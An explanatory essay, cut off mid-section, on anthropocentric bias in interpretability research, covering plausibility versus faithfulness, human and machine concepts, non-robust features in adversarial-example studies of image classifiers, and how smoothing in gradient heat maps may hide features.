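# Anthropocentric bias in how interpretability methods are tuned and evaluated

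## What the bias is and what it could hide

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes. Its audience is human, and researchers have often preferred methods whose results people recognise, such as a heat map that highlights the dog in a photograph or an internal signal that fits the label "text in French". Anthropocentric bias in interpretability means favouring a method, or a way of running it, because its output matches human concepts, whether or not it matches what the network computes. The bias would do little harm if networks used the same concepts as people. But if some of their concepts are different, the bias could hide those concepts, and the remaining explanations would still look good.

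### Networks, features and explanations

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A training procedure sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce those errors. A layer's activations are the numbers it holds while the network processes a given input.

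Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers know every weight in a network and can repeat any run exactly, yet typically still do not know how the network performs its task. They lack a higher-level description in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network computes and can use, such as whether an image contains a curved edge or whether a sentence is a question. Mathematically, it is a function of the input. Many researchers go further and treat it as a direction in the space of activations, so that a weighted sum of the activations gives the feature's strength. Elhage and colleagues (2022), who treat features this way in their work on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, note that this is not a trivial claim.

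An explanation method is any procedure that takes a network and returns an account of what it computes. The account may be a heat map over the pixels of an image, a score for how well some concept can be read from the activations, or a sentence of English. Most methods also have settings that someone must choose before running them, such as how much to smooth the heat map or which layer to examine. Different settings can give different accounts of the same network, so whoever chooses them needs a standard for choosing.

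### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

People easily confuse two standards for judging explanations of a model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a second program could learn from explanations people have written and produce similar text about a network's decisions. The text will sound right because the program learned to imitate human explanations, but nothing guarantees that it describes the network. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

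The two standards are also measured differently. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on detecting hate speech, treats an explanation as a set of words in a post. Its plausibility is the overlap between those words and the words that human annotators marked. Its faithfulness depends on how the network's confidence changes when someone deletes the chosen words or keeps only them. Suppose a network flags a post mainly because of a spelling habit common among the hateful posters in its training data. A list of the insults in the post would then score well on plausibility but badly on faithfulness.

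Faithfulness is much harder to assess than plausibility. Nobody can observe a network's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating them as an open problem. Accepted measures can even rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a faithful explanation to reproduce the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, since two different procedures can give the same answers. Plausibility can be judged at a glance, which is probably a good part of the bias's appeal.

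### Anthropomorphic and anthropocentric bias

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) roughly define anthropocentric bias as evaluating language models by human standards without adequate reason, and refusing to accept that genuine competence might differ from human competence. They describe anthropomorphism, the more familiar worry, as attributing human qualities to the models without justification.

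They identify two forms of it. "Auxiliary oversight" is the assumption that a failed test always shows a missing ability. For example, the format of the question may cause a model to do badly when a prompt asks which of two sentences is better English, even though the model assigns the higher probability to the grammatical one. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is the assumption that any strategy unlike the human one must lack generality. They argue that a model that had learned a general method of addition would be competent at addition, even if no human adds that way.

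Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, takes the same contrast from research on animal minds, where anthropomorphism leads to false positives and anthropocentrism leads to false negatives. For example, someone who assumes that only animals that navigate by sight can form mental maps will rule out bats and dolphins, which might build theirs by echolocation.

These writers are concerned with judging abilities. Interpretability researchers judge explanations, so the corresponding false negative is an accurate account of a network that nobody keeps because nobody recognises it. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, explicitly extend the concern to interpretability and call much of the field "methodologically anthropocentric". The two biases lead to opposite errors in judging abilities, but in interpretability a single decision can commit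 both. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, discuss a unit in a language model whose activity tracks the sentiment of a text fairly well. Labelling it "sentiment" credits the network with a human concept it may not quite have, and also discourages anyone from looking for whatever else the unit does. They would rather give it a new word, as a reminder that the network's concept probably differs from the human one.

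### What people represent and what machines represent

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher, draws what humans represent and what machines represent as two overlapping circles, H and M. She presented the idea in a 2022 keynote, which AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) summarises, and *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the diagram. The overlap, M∩H, holds what both represent, H − M holds what only humans represent, and M − H holds what only machines represent. Kim's standard example from M − H is a move that surprised expert commentators, move 37 in the second game of the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol.

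Schut and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have tried to "shoehorn" M into the overlap between M and H, with limited success. Kim (2023) makes a similar criticism in *Alignment and Interpretability* and applies it to much of her own earlier work. She says researchers "pretended M is H" because they had nothing better.

The circles' crisp edges are a simplification, since Hewitt and colleagues expect careful inspection to show that most concepts that seem to lie in the overlap differ between people and machines. The circles' sizes carry no information, because nobody has measured what they represent. Pierucci and colleagues define H differently, as only the part of a model's representations that people can interpret, so their H lies wholly inside M. The region of interest, M outside H, is much the same in both versions.

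### Three kinds of non-human feature

A non-human feature is one that a network uses but that people have no ready concept for. The term covers three different situations, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

People cannot perceive some of the features a network may use. A classifier may respond to faint pixel patterns that no viewer notices, and these "non-robust features" are the best-known evidence on the subject. An electronic nose is further from human experience. As Pierucci and colleagues point out, it registers a chemical as the joint response of an array of gas sensors over time, and a network that learns from such signals may draw distinctions that people cannot sense and have no word for. People might still come to understand these features, just as physicists understand ultraviolet light without seeing it. It is also not obvious that a network should ignore them.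 Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, an earlier draft of his paper, asks whether AI systems should detect only what is natural for humans or anything that is objectively valid and useful for prediction, and finds the narrower answer hard to justify without anthropocentrism.

There are other features that people could learn but have not yet named. Kim compares them to the Korean word *jeong*, an attachment somewhere between liking and love that only grows over time. English has no single word for it, but a patient listener can learn the idea. The chess concepts that Schut and colleagues drew from the program AlphaZero seem to be of this kind, since they report that grandmasters could learn from them.

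The hardest case is a feature that people could not learn however well someone taught it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to the machine's computation but that nobody can effectively translate. If a network relied on many of them, interpretability might fail. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is their name for the hope that this is not so. Its strong version holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and its weak version claims only that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for either version and invite others to prove or refute them.

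Pierucci and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for the opposite view. Each property of a network's internal states corresponds to the set of states that have it. If there are infinitely many possible states, as in the usual idealisation, Cantor's theorem implies that there are uncountably many such sets, but any language has only countably many finite descriptions. Some properties therefore have no finite description. The result is weaker for real networks, which store numbers to finite precision. N possible states give 2^N properties, and one could in principle specify each by listing its states, though the list might be hopelessly long. The argument also has limited force because the same reasoning applies to a thermometer, whose idealised readings form an infinite set, and because almost all the properties it counts are arbitrary collections of states that no system uses. Pierucci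 and colleagues concede this last point and leave it to experiment whether trained models use anything beyond human concepts.

A vision test can show that people do not perceive a feature, and a successful lesson shows that they can learn one. Showing that a feature is unlearnable is harder, because a failed lesson might only reflect poor teaching. The evidence for that claim will always be repeated failures to teach the feature.

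### Do networks learn both?

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. He imagines a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It might use the shape that defines each class, other cues that people use, such as shoelaces, or accidents of the dataset, such as the background. It might also use a texture typical of sweaters, which is a reliable cue that people ignore. Only the texture is a candidate non-human feature, because the accidents are often easy to name. For example, a classifier that separates huskies from wolves by the snow behind them is making a bad mistake with an ordinary human concept.

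Freiesleben relies mainly on three findings. Engineers can reuse parts of a trained network on related tasks with little new data, so the network must have learned something general. Tests with human-chosen concepts show that changing some of them changes the network's predictions. And alterations to an image too small for people to notice can change the network's label from "panda" to "gibbon", which suggests that the network relies on something people do not use. Freiesleben concludes that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts, and leaves open whether people could in principle understand the non-human ones. He adds, labeling it speculation, that useful concepts humans do not use probably outnumber those they do.

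The mixed conclusion seems right, though his evidence comes mainly from networks trained on labelled examples, especially image classifiers. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) extends the argument to language models, where many extracted features do not map cleanly onto human categories. That is suggestive, but a feature can look muddled either because the network uses an unfamiliar concept or because the extraction went badly.

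### An invented example

A small calculation shows what the bias could cost. Suppose a network's output is

y = f₁ + 2·f₂

where f₁ and f₂ are independent features, each with a variance of 1. People have a name for f₁ and none for f₂. The variance of the output is 1² + 2² = 5. An explanation that shows only f₁ accounts for 1 of those 5 units, or one fifth. An explanation that shows only f₂, perhaps as "direction 212, which we can measure but not describe", accounts for four fifths. Rank the two by how well people agree with them and f₁ wins easily.

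This loss matters in practice. If both features follow a normal distribution, someone who knows only f₁ can correctly guess whether the output will be above or below its average about 65% of the time, compared with 85% for someone who knows only f₂. Yet the explanation in terms of f₁ contains no false statement, and raising f₁ by one unit does raise the output by one unit. The explanation would therefore pass a check that tests only whether the named feature is real and has an effect.

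The example assumes that f₁ and f₂ are independent, but in many real cases features are correlated, which makes the error harder to notice. Suppose f₁ and f₂ have a correlation of 0.5 on ordinary data, with the formula unchanged. The output's variance rises to 7, and f₁ alone now accounts for four sevenths of it, because f₁ partly predicts f₂. At a correlation of 0.9, the share is 91%. An analyst would attribute the unfamiliar feature's effect to the familiar one, and would discover the mistake only on inputs where the correlation no longer held.

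Tuning can introduce the same bias earlier and less visibly. Suppose a method has a setting that brings out f₁ at one end of its range and f₂ at the other. A researcher who adjusts the setting until the output reads well will end up at f₁, and f₂ will never appear in the results for anyone to reject.

### When the bias would matter

This bias matters in practice only if non-human features exist, networks rely on them, and current ways of choosing methods and settings miss them.

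For an unnamed feature to matter, the model must rely on it as well as contain it. If the 2 in the formula were 0.1, f₁ would account for 99% of the variance, and the unnamed feature would still exist but would hardly matter. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept: the part should become active when the concept is present, and removing or altering the part should remove or change the concept's effect on the prediction. An unfamiliar pattern of activity that meets only the first condition may have no effect on the prediction.

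It is hard to tell whether current practice misses such features. Researchers have good reason to prefer readable output, since an explanation that nobody can follow is of limited use and unreadable output is very often noise. But selecting for readability screens out non-human features along with the noise, without distinguishing between them. Measuring what an explanation leaves out can help. In the example, it would show that four fifths of the variance was missing even if nobody could say what f₂ was.

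Pierucci and colleagues draw a comparison with Fermi's question about why nobody has met aliens in so large a universe. Networks could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet interpretability researchers keep finding refusal, sentiment and truthfulness. Pierucci and colleagues accept that models that learn mostly from human writing should share many human concepts. But researchers have mostly looked for concepts they could specify beforehand, and have commonly judged even the more open-ended searches by whether the results could be labelled coherently. Such a search would return mainly familiar concepts whether non-human features were rare or common, so we can infer little from its successes about how many non-human features there are.

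## Image features that networks use and people cannot see

The best-known evidence that networks use features people cannot see comes from image classifiers, which sort photographs into a fixed list of classes. In one adversarial example, a picture altered to cause a mistake, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes the network label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The network might be responding to something real in photographs that people miss, or it might only have a flaw.

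### How to make an adversarial example

An attacker usually starts with an image x and a wrong class t. The attacker looks for an image x′ that the network assigns to t and that stays close to x:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The budget ε limits the change. One common measure of change is the largest shift in any single pixel value. Under this measure, a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Another measure is the square root of the summed squared changes over the whole image.

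Anyone who has the network's weights can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the probability of class t. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises this probability, brings the image back within the budget if it is outside, and repeats.

Many adversarial examples made to fool one network also fool networks with other designs and other training images, often into the same wrong label. Researchers first expected each example to fool only the network under attack, as Buckner (2020) recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. Separately trained networks are unlikely to share a random flaw, so this transfer suggests that they have all learned something from the data.

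### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that what the networks share is a set of patterns that really do predict the label. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over any other equally predictive pattern.

Their definitions assume two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function from images to numbers, normalized to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

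- A feature is useful if it correlates with the label: E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, where E is the average over the data.
- A feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to every image: E[inf y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where "inf" picks the most damaging change δ from a permitted set Δ.
- A useful, non-robust feature is useful on ordinary data but fails the robustness condition for every γ ≥ 0. In other words, the worst permitted changes make its correlation with the label negative.

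Human perception affects these definitions only through Δ, which researchers fill with changes that people ignore. Someone with different eyesight might choose a different Δ and get a different list of non-robust features. For this reason, Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon.

### Ten thousand weak clues

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had already used a toy model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) to show how a feature can be both highly predictive and very fragile. In the model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong coordinate, x₁, equals y 95% of the time. There are also many weak coordinates, say 10,000, each normally distributed with mean 0.03·y and variance 1.

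A single weak coordinate is almost useless by itself, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 also has mean 0.03·y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that reports the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time and is clearly more accurate than one that relies on x₁.

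Suppose an attacker shifts every weak coordinate by 0.06 against the label. Each shift is small compared with the coordinate's standard deviation of 1, but it moves the mean of the average from 0.03·y to −0.03·y, and the classifier is now wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same shift takes x₁ from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so its sign does not change.

The definitions of Ilyas and colleagues lead to the same conclusion. On the scale they require, the average has a usefulness of 0.95 and x₁ has 0.90. The worst-case shift of 0.06 lowers these to −0.95 and 0.84, so the average is a useful, non-robust feature and x₁ is a robust one.

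No training method or amount of data could avoid the problem here. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an error rate of e on ordinary data is right at most 19·e of the time under this attack. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features by training classifiers on images whose labels look wrong to people. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine classes. The procedure had six steps.

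1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original photographs.
2. Choose a new target class for each photograph. In random relabelling, every class is equally likely. In fixed relabelling, the target depends on the true class, so that every bird might become a "cat" and every cat a "deer".
3. Alter the photograph within a small budget until the classifier assigns it to the target class.
4. Store the altered photograph with the target class as its label. To a person, the picture still shows a bird and the label "cat" is a mistake.
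5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these pictures and labels.
6. Test the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their true labels.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The fixed relabelling is more telling because the visible content of its pictures is misleading. A person who learned from that content would conclude that bird-shaped things are called cats, and get every ordinary photograph wrong. The new network classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so it must have learned from the faint alterations something that also holds for real photographs of cats.

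The same idea could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures made with ResNet-50 under fixed relabelling. The designs that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples, as one would expect if the networks share features.

### Leaks, errors and bugs

Several researchers tested these claims in a 2019 discussion in the journal *Distill*. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations contained faint traces of robust, visible features. An alteration that pushes a picture towards "frog" might make it slightly greener. Goh trained a simple linear classifier on robust features alone. With random relabelling, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test, so leakage explains a fair part of the 63.3%, and 23.5% is only a lower bound on its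 effect. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure. With fixed relabelling, the same method scored 6.81%, worse than guessing.

The difference makes sense because random relabelling leaves visible features uncorrelated with the new labels, so even a faint trace can make them predictive. Under fixed relabelling, visible features strongly indicate the wrong class, and a small alteration cannot reverse that. The claim that non-robust features can suffice therefore rests mainly on the fixed version.

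Its accuracy varies widely between laboratories. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 33.4%, and Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, got 21.9%. Both results are well above chance.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can also learn from wrong labels on unaltered pictures. Wallace treats the relabelling experiments as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agree that something similar happens in both cases. In their example, a mediocre classifier may label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear on green backgrounds. A second network that learns from this error picks up the link between green and frogs,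 which helps it classify real photographs. Anyone can see green, so learning from labels that look absurd does not by itself prove that the useful feature is invisible. In the relabelling experiments, the evidence that people cannot see the feature depends on how small the alterations are.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) disputed the more general idea that adversarial examples reveal features. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks and searched for alterations that fooled a target network but not the extra ones. These alterations fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. A new network also learned nothing useful from them. When trained on images altered this way and relabelled by a fixed rule, it scored 2.5% on the true labels, compared with 23.7% when the standard attack was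 used.

Another of Nakkiran's experiments used images that were entirely black or entirely white, with a little pixel noise. A simple classifier can tell them apart even when they are heavily altered. But Nakkiran gave 10% of the images the wrong label and trained a network until it had memorised nearly all of them. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then reversed the network's answer on almost every test image, although the images contain no subtle clues to exploit. Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They claim only that some adversarial examples work through useful features.

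The proportion of each kind seems to depend on the size of the alteration. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and measured how far each adversarial example changed the copies' average output. They call an example an "adversarial bug" if it exploits a blind spot of one particular network and so hardly affects the copies. With alterations limited to 1/255, 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network changed the copies' average output by less than a tenth of the typical difference between images of the two classes. The share fell to 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs are also less stable. When they randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured the images, the network kept its wrong answer for 95% of standard adversarial examples, but returned to the correct answer for 86% of examples designed not to transfer.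 They expect a continuum between the two kinds.

A single adversarial example is therefore weak evidence for a non-human feature. Freiesleben's argument from the panda and the gibbon needs at least some evidence that the same alteration affects other networks.

Nakkiran also calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous because every dataset has features that satisfy it. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows why by combining a robust, useful feature with a fragile component that predicts nothing. If the robust feature is "has pointed ears", the mixture is useful because of the ears and fragile because of the added component, so it meets the definition without containing any hidden clue. This is a fair objection to the definition, but it does not explain the experiment's results. An attack on such a mixture would change only the fragile component, so a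 network trained after fixed relabelling would learn to link pointed ears with the wrong class. It would then fail on ordinary photographs, but the networks in the experiment did not.

### How much do ordinary classifiers rely on them?

The accuracy of 43.7% measures what a network can achieve when non-robust features are the only reliable guide to the label. It does not mean that those features supply 44 of the 95 percentage points that an ordinary classifier scores. In ordinary photographs, robust and non-robust features indicate the same label, so accuracy alone cannot show how much each contributes.

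Engstrom and colleagues report that their networks generalised better to the hidden association than to the visible one after fixed relabelling. Nakkiran's results are more mixed. With one way of limiting the alterations, 33.2% of the new network's answers on ordinary photographs followed the hidden features and 27.3% followed the visible ones. With another, 23.7% followed the hidden features and 40.4% followed the visible ones. The details of the attack evidently affect which features a network's answers follow more often.

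There is more direct evidence that networks rely on non-robust features. If altering these features changes a network's answer, they affect that answer, which has not been shown for many proposed features. Networks also lose accuracy when they are trained to resist attacks. This adversarial training uses the worst altered version of each image, which discourages the network from using fragile features. Crawford and colleagues' ordinary network scored 94.1% on CIFAR-10, and their adversarially trained one scored 87.8%. The loss may have several causes, but a loss of this kind is what one would expect if fragile features had been helping the network classify images correctly.

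### A dependence on the training method

Ilyas and colleagues had studied non-robust features in supervised learning, in which people label each image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined whether these features also help networks that learn by three methods that need no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to match different altered views of the same picture; in masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches; and diffusion models learn to remove noise.

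Li and colleagues built their training images with another technique from Ilyas and colleagues, which adjusts an unrelated picture until a network's late activations match those for a chosen photograph. The result carries mostly non-robust features of the photograph if the network is an ordinary classifier, and mostly robust ones if it has had adversarial training. Li and colleagues trained networks on each set of images by all four methods, then trained a simple classifier on the networks' activations. Relative usefulness is the classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy that the same method gives with the original photographs.

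On CIFAR-10, the lowest relative usefulness across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. In earlier results from Ilyas and colleagues, which covered only supervised learning, the two had looked almost equally useful, at 0.854 and 0.823. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different supervised designs but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

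Li and colleagues also conclude that such features are not "real", because truly useful features, "*e.g.*, those utilized by humans", should work under many kinds of training. That standard may be sensible for choosing features to build on, but it is wrong for explaining a particular network. If a supervised classifier bases its answer on a shortcut, an accurate explanation has to include the shortcut, even if no other network would use it. Li and colleagues do rule out a broader reading of the 2019 results, that photographs contain hidden information any capable network will find. Networks trained by the other three methods have their own non-robust features, which also transfer badly.

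### Fragments of familiar things

A feature that looks like noise to people can still be related to something they recognise. Springer and colleagues suggest that a non-robust feature might respond either to an accident of the dataset, unconnected with anything people recognise, or to a small part of a familiar pattern, such as a dog's nose, which looks meaningless in isolation and which an attacker can easily imitate.

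To tell these apart, they trained classifiers on relabelled images, so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested them on images in which only robust features were useful. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the classifiers should have done no better than chance. After random relabelling they scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10 and 24% to 31% on a nine-class ImageNet set. (These ranges leave out test images made with an ordinary network.)

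Fixed relabelling is a stricter test because it rules out leakage. If hidden and visible features were separate, fixed relabelling should push accuracy below chance, but accuracy was 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on the ImageNet set. The CIFAR-10 scores are weak evidence because they are barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The ImageNet result is clearer. If Springer and colleagues' interpretation is right, some non-robust features are less foreign than they look, because they belong to things people already have names for.

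### Slight human sensitivity

People may be somewhat sensitive to adversarial alterations. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that alterations designed for networks biased people towards the target class when they had little time to look. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often anticipate how a machine would label an adversarial image, even one that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes this agreement between people and machines largely to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. Agreement fell to near chance when the experimenters controlled for these factors.

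*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a more careful test with much fainter changes. People viewed two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked. One was altered towards one wrong class, such as "cat", and the other towards a different wrong class. People then had to say which looked more like a cat, even if both plainly showed an omelette. With changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, 52% of their choices matched the prediction from the networks' responses, where guessing would give 50%. For a network that was not used to make the alterations, the figure was 85.3%. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared effect to subtle statistical patterns in natural images that influence both people and networks.

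The human effect is real but very small, with a preference of 52%. That falls far short of the standard that *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) sets for a human adversarial example, which is a tiny alteration that makes a person classify a picture of bananas as, say, a crocodile.

On this evidence, people and networks differ partly in how much weight they give to the same patterns. Kim's two circles cannot show such a difference, because a feature is either inside a circle or outside it. But people's slight sensitivity to a feature does not make it intelligible to them, since someone whose choices shift by two percentage points still cannot point to the pattern or say what it is.

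### Real patterns and artefacts

Useful features need not correspond to anything in the world that a scientist would want to study. Buckner argues that the debate has relied too much on a choice between signal and noise, and adds a third category, the artefact. For example, a lens flare in a photograph helps predict where the light source is, but the camera's lens produces its shape. Buckner also used to get migraine auras when cycling through a particular German forest in flickering sunlight. During that period, the aura was a perfect predictor of being in the forest, but it was not a property of the trees.

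Non-robust features might be like this, but people's inability to recognise them does not show that they are. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people. Those contrasts are real and may matter for understanding the birds' mating displays.

Buckner suggests testing whether the same feature appears under many different methods, and whether acting on it changes anything else in the world. The evidence on the first test is mixed. Non-robust features recur across network designs, which is evidence that they are not quirks of one design. But they mostly fail to carry over between training methods, which suggests that they are at least partly products of supervised training.

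Whether a feature is an artefact matters less for interpretability than for science. Anyone who wants to predict a network's mistakes needs to know which features it relies on, including artefacts.

### Do "priors" on explanations hide features?

Some explanation methods impose "priors", built-in preferences for a certain kind of output, such as smooth heat maps or regularised pictures of what a unit responds to. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these priors hide features that are meaningful and predictive to the model. They add that while a model relies on non-robust features, nobody can expect its explanations to be both human-meaningful and faithful.

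The claim that a prior hides what a network uses is persuasive when the prior removes that kind of information. Engstrom and colleagues discuss a finding by Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer that networks can learn to classify photographs from their high-frequency component alone (the fine detail that varies from pixel to pixel). A method that smooths its output would discard much of that detail, whether or not the network depended on it.

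The toy model shows how tests on ordinary data could miss the omission. Suppose an explanation method is biased toward single clear causes and attributes the classifier's predictions to x₁, when the classifier ignores x₁ and averages the 10,000 weak coordinates. Predictions based on x₁ will still match the classifier's on about 95% of ordinary inputs, because both are usually right. After the attacker's shift, they match on only about 5%.

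The stronger claim is almost true by definition if "human-meaningful" means recognisable at a glance. If it means understandable, the toy model is a counterexample, because the description "the classifier averages 10,000 slightly informative coordinates" is faithful and easy to follow. Nobody has a comparably short description of the non-robust features in real photographs, but that may be a gap in current knowledge rather than a permanent limit. The relabelling experiments test classifiers, not explanation methods, so they do not measure how much any given method leaves out.

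Ilyas and colleagues recommend building human preferences into the training of the network instead of adding them to the explanation afterwards. Adversarial training does this to some extent. Tsipras and colleagues plotted which pixels most affected a network's error, and found that the plots for adversarially trained networks followed visible objects much more closely. These plots are easier to read because the network itself has changed, though the change usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

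Choosing training images that look right to people is not enough to achieve the same thing. Crawford and colleagues trained an ordinary network on images that supposedly contained only robust features and that visibly resembled their labels. Against alterations of up to 8/255, the network was right 2.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network, and most of the successful attacks exploited non-robust features. Although the images looked right to people, the network had evidently learned features from them that people do not notice.

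### Unfamiliar clues to familiar categories

These experiments are good evidence that supervised image classifiers use patterns that people barely perceive, if at all. The fixed relabelling result holds up against the main objections, and the patterns change the networks' answers. An explanation that shows only visible shapes can therefore miss part of what such a classifier does.

These features offer much less support for non-human abstract concepts. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as useful if it correlates with a label, and people chose the labels. A network that detects cats from a faint texture is using an unfamiliar clue to identify a category people already have. The clues are also tied to small changes in pixel values, and some may be fragments of ordinary noses and whiskers.

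An abstract non-human concept would be different. It might group situations in a way that cuts across all human categories but still helps the network decide what to do. A classifier that has to sort photographs into "cat", "deer" and eight other human categories offers little opportunity to find one.

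## Choosing heat maps and feature pictures because they look right

The relabelling experiments showed that image classifiers can rely on patterns people do not see. Whether anyone notices such a pattern in a given classifier depends on the explanation method. Heat maps mark the pixels that matter to one decision, and feature pictures show an input that strongly activates some part of the network. Both look noisy in their basic form, and researchers have often judged by eye how to clean them up.

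### Gradient heat maps and smoothing

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on one of these scores. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would give the ranking. A real network's score S is more complicated, but very close to a given image x₀ it behaves roughly like a weighted sum:

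S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

Each entry of w is the derivative of the class score with respect to one pixel value, or how fast the score changes as that value changes. One backward pass computes all the derivatives. At each pixel, the heat map shows the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels. Simonyan and colleagues expected the brightest pixels to lie on the object.

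In practice the maps are speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that much of the speckle was meaningless. When they moved a short way from one image to another that looked identical, the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply, although the network classified every image along the way correctly. They acknowledged that the speckle might be accurate, since pixels scattered across the image could be central to the network's decision.

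Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps:

smoothed map = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise)

Here M is the ordinary map, n is the number of noisy copies and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues knew of no accepted numerical test for a map, so they chose both settings by looking at the results. Noise of 10% to 20% of the image's range of pixel values seemed to give sharp maps that kept the picture's structure, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. One of their criteria was "visual coherence", which they explained as highlights on the object and not the background.

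Averaging removes sensitivity that varies between nearly identical images. Suppose the derivative for pixel A is +1 on half the noisy copies and −1 on the rest, while for pixel B it is always 0.3. The ordinary map shows A as brighter. In an average over 50 copies, A typically has a magnitude of about 0.1 and B still has 0.3, so B is brighter. The averaged map is a reasonable summary of how the network treats images of this kind, but it leaves out how sensitive the network was to A on the original image.

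SmoothGrad, however, leaves some faint patterns in place. A classifier that adds up 10,000 weak clues with fixed weights has the same derivatives for every image, so averaging them over noisy copies of an image leaves the heat map unchanged. So the argument that priors hide non-robust features applies to some kinds of smoothing much more than others.

### Making a picture of what a unit responds to

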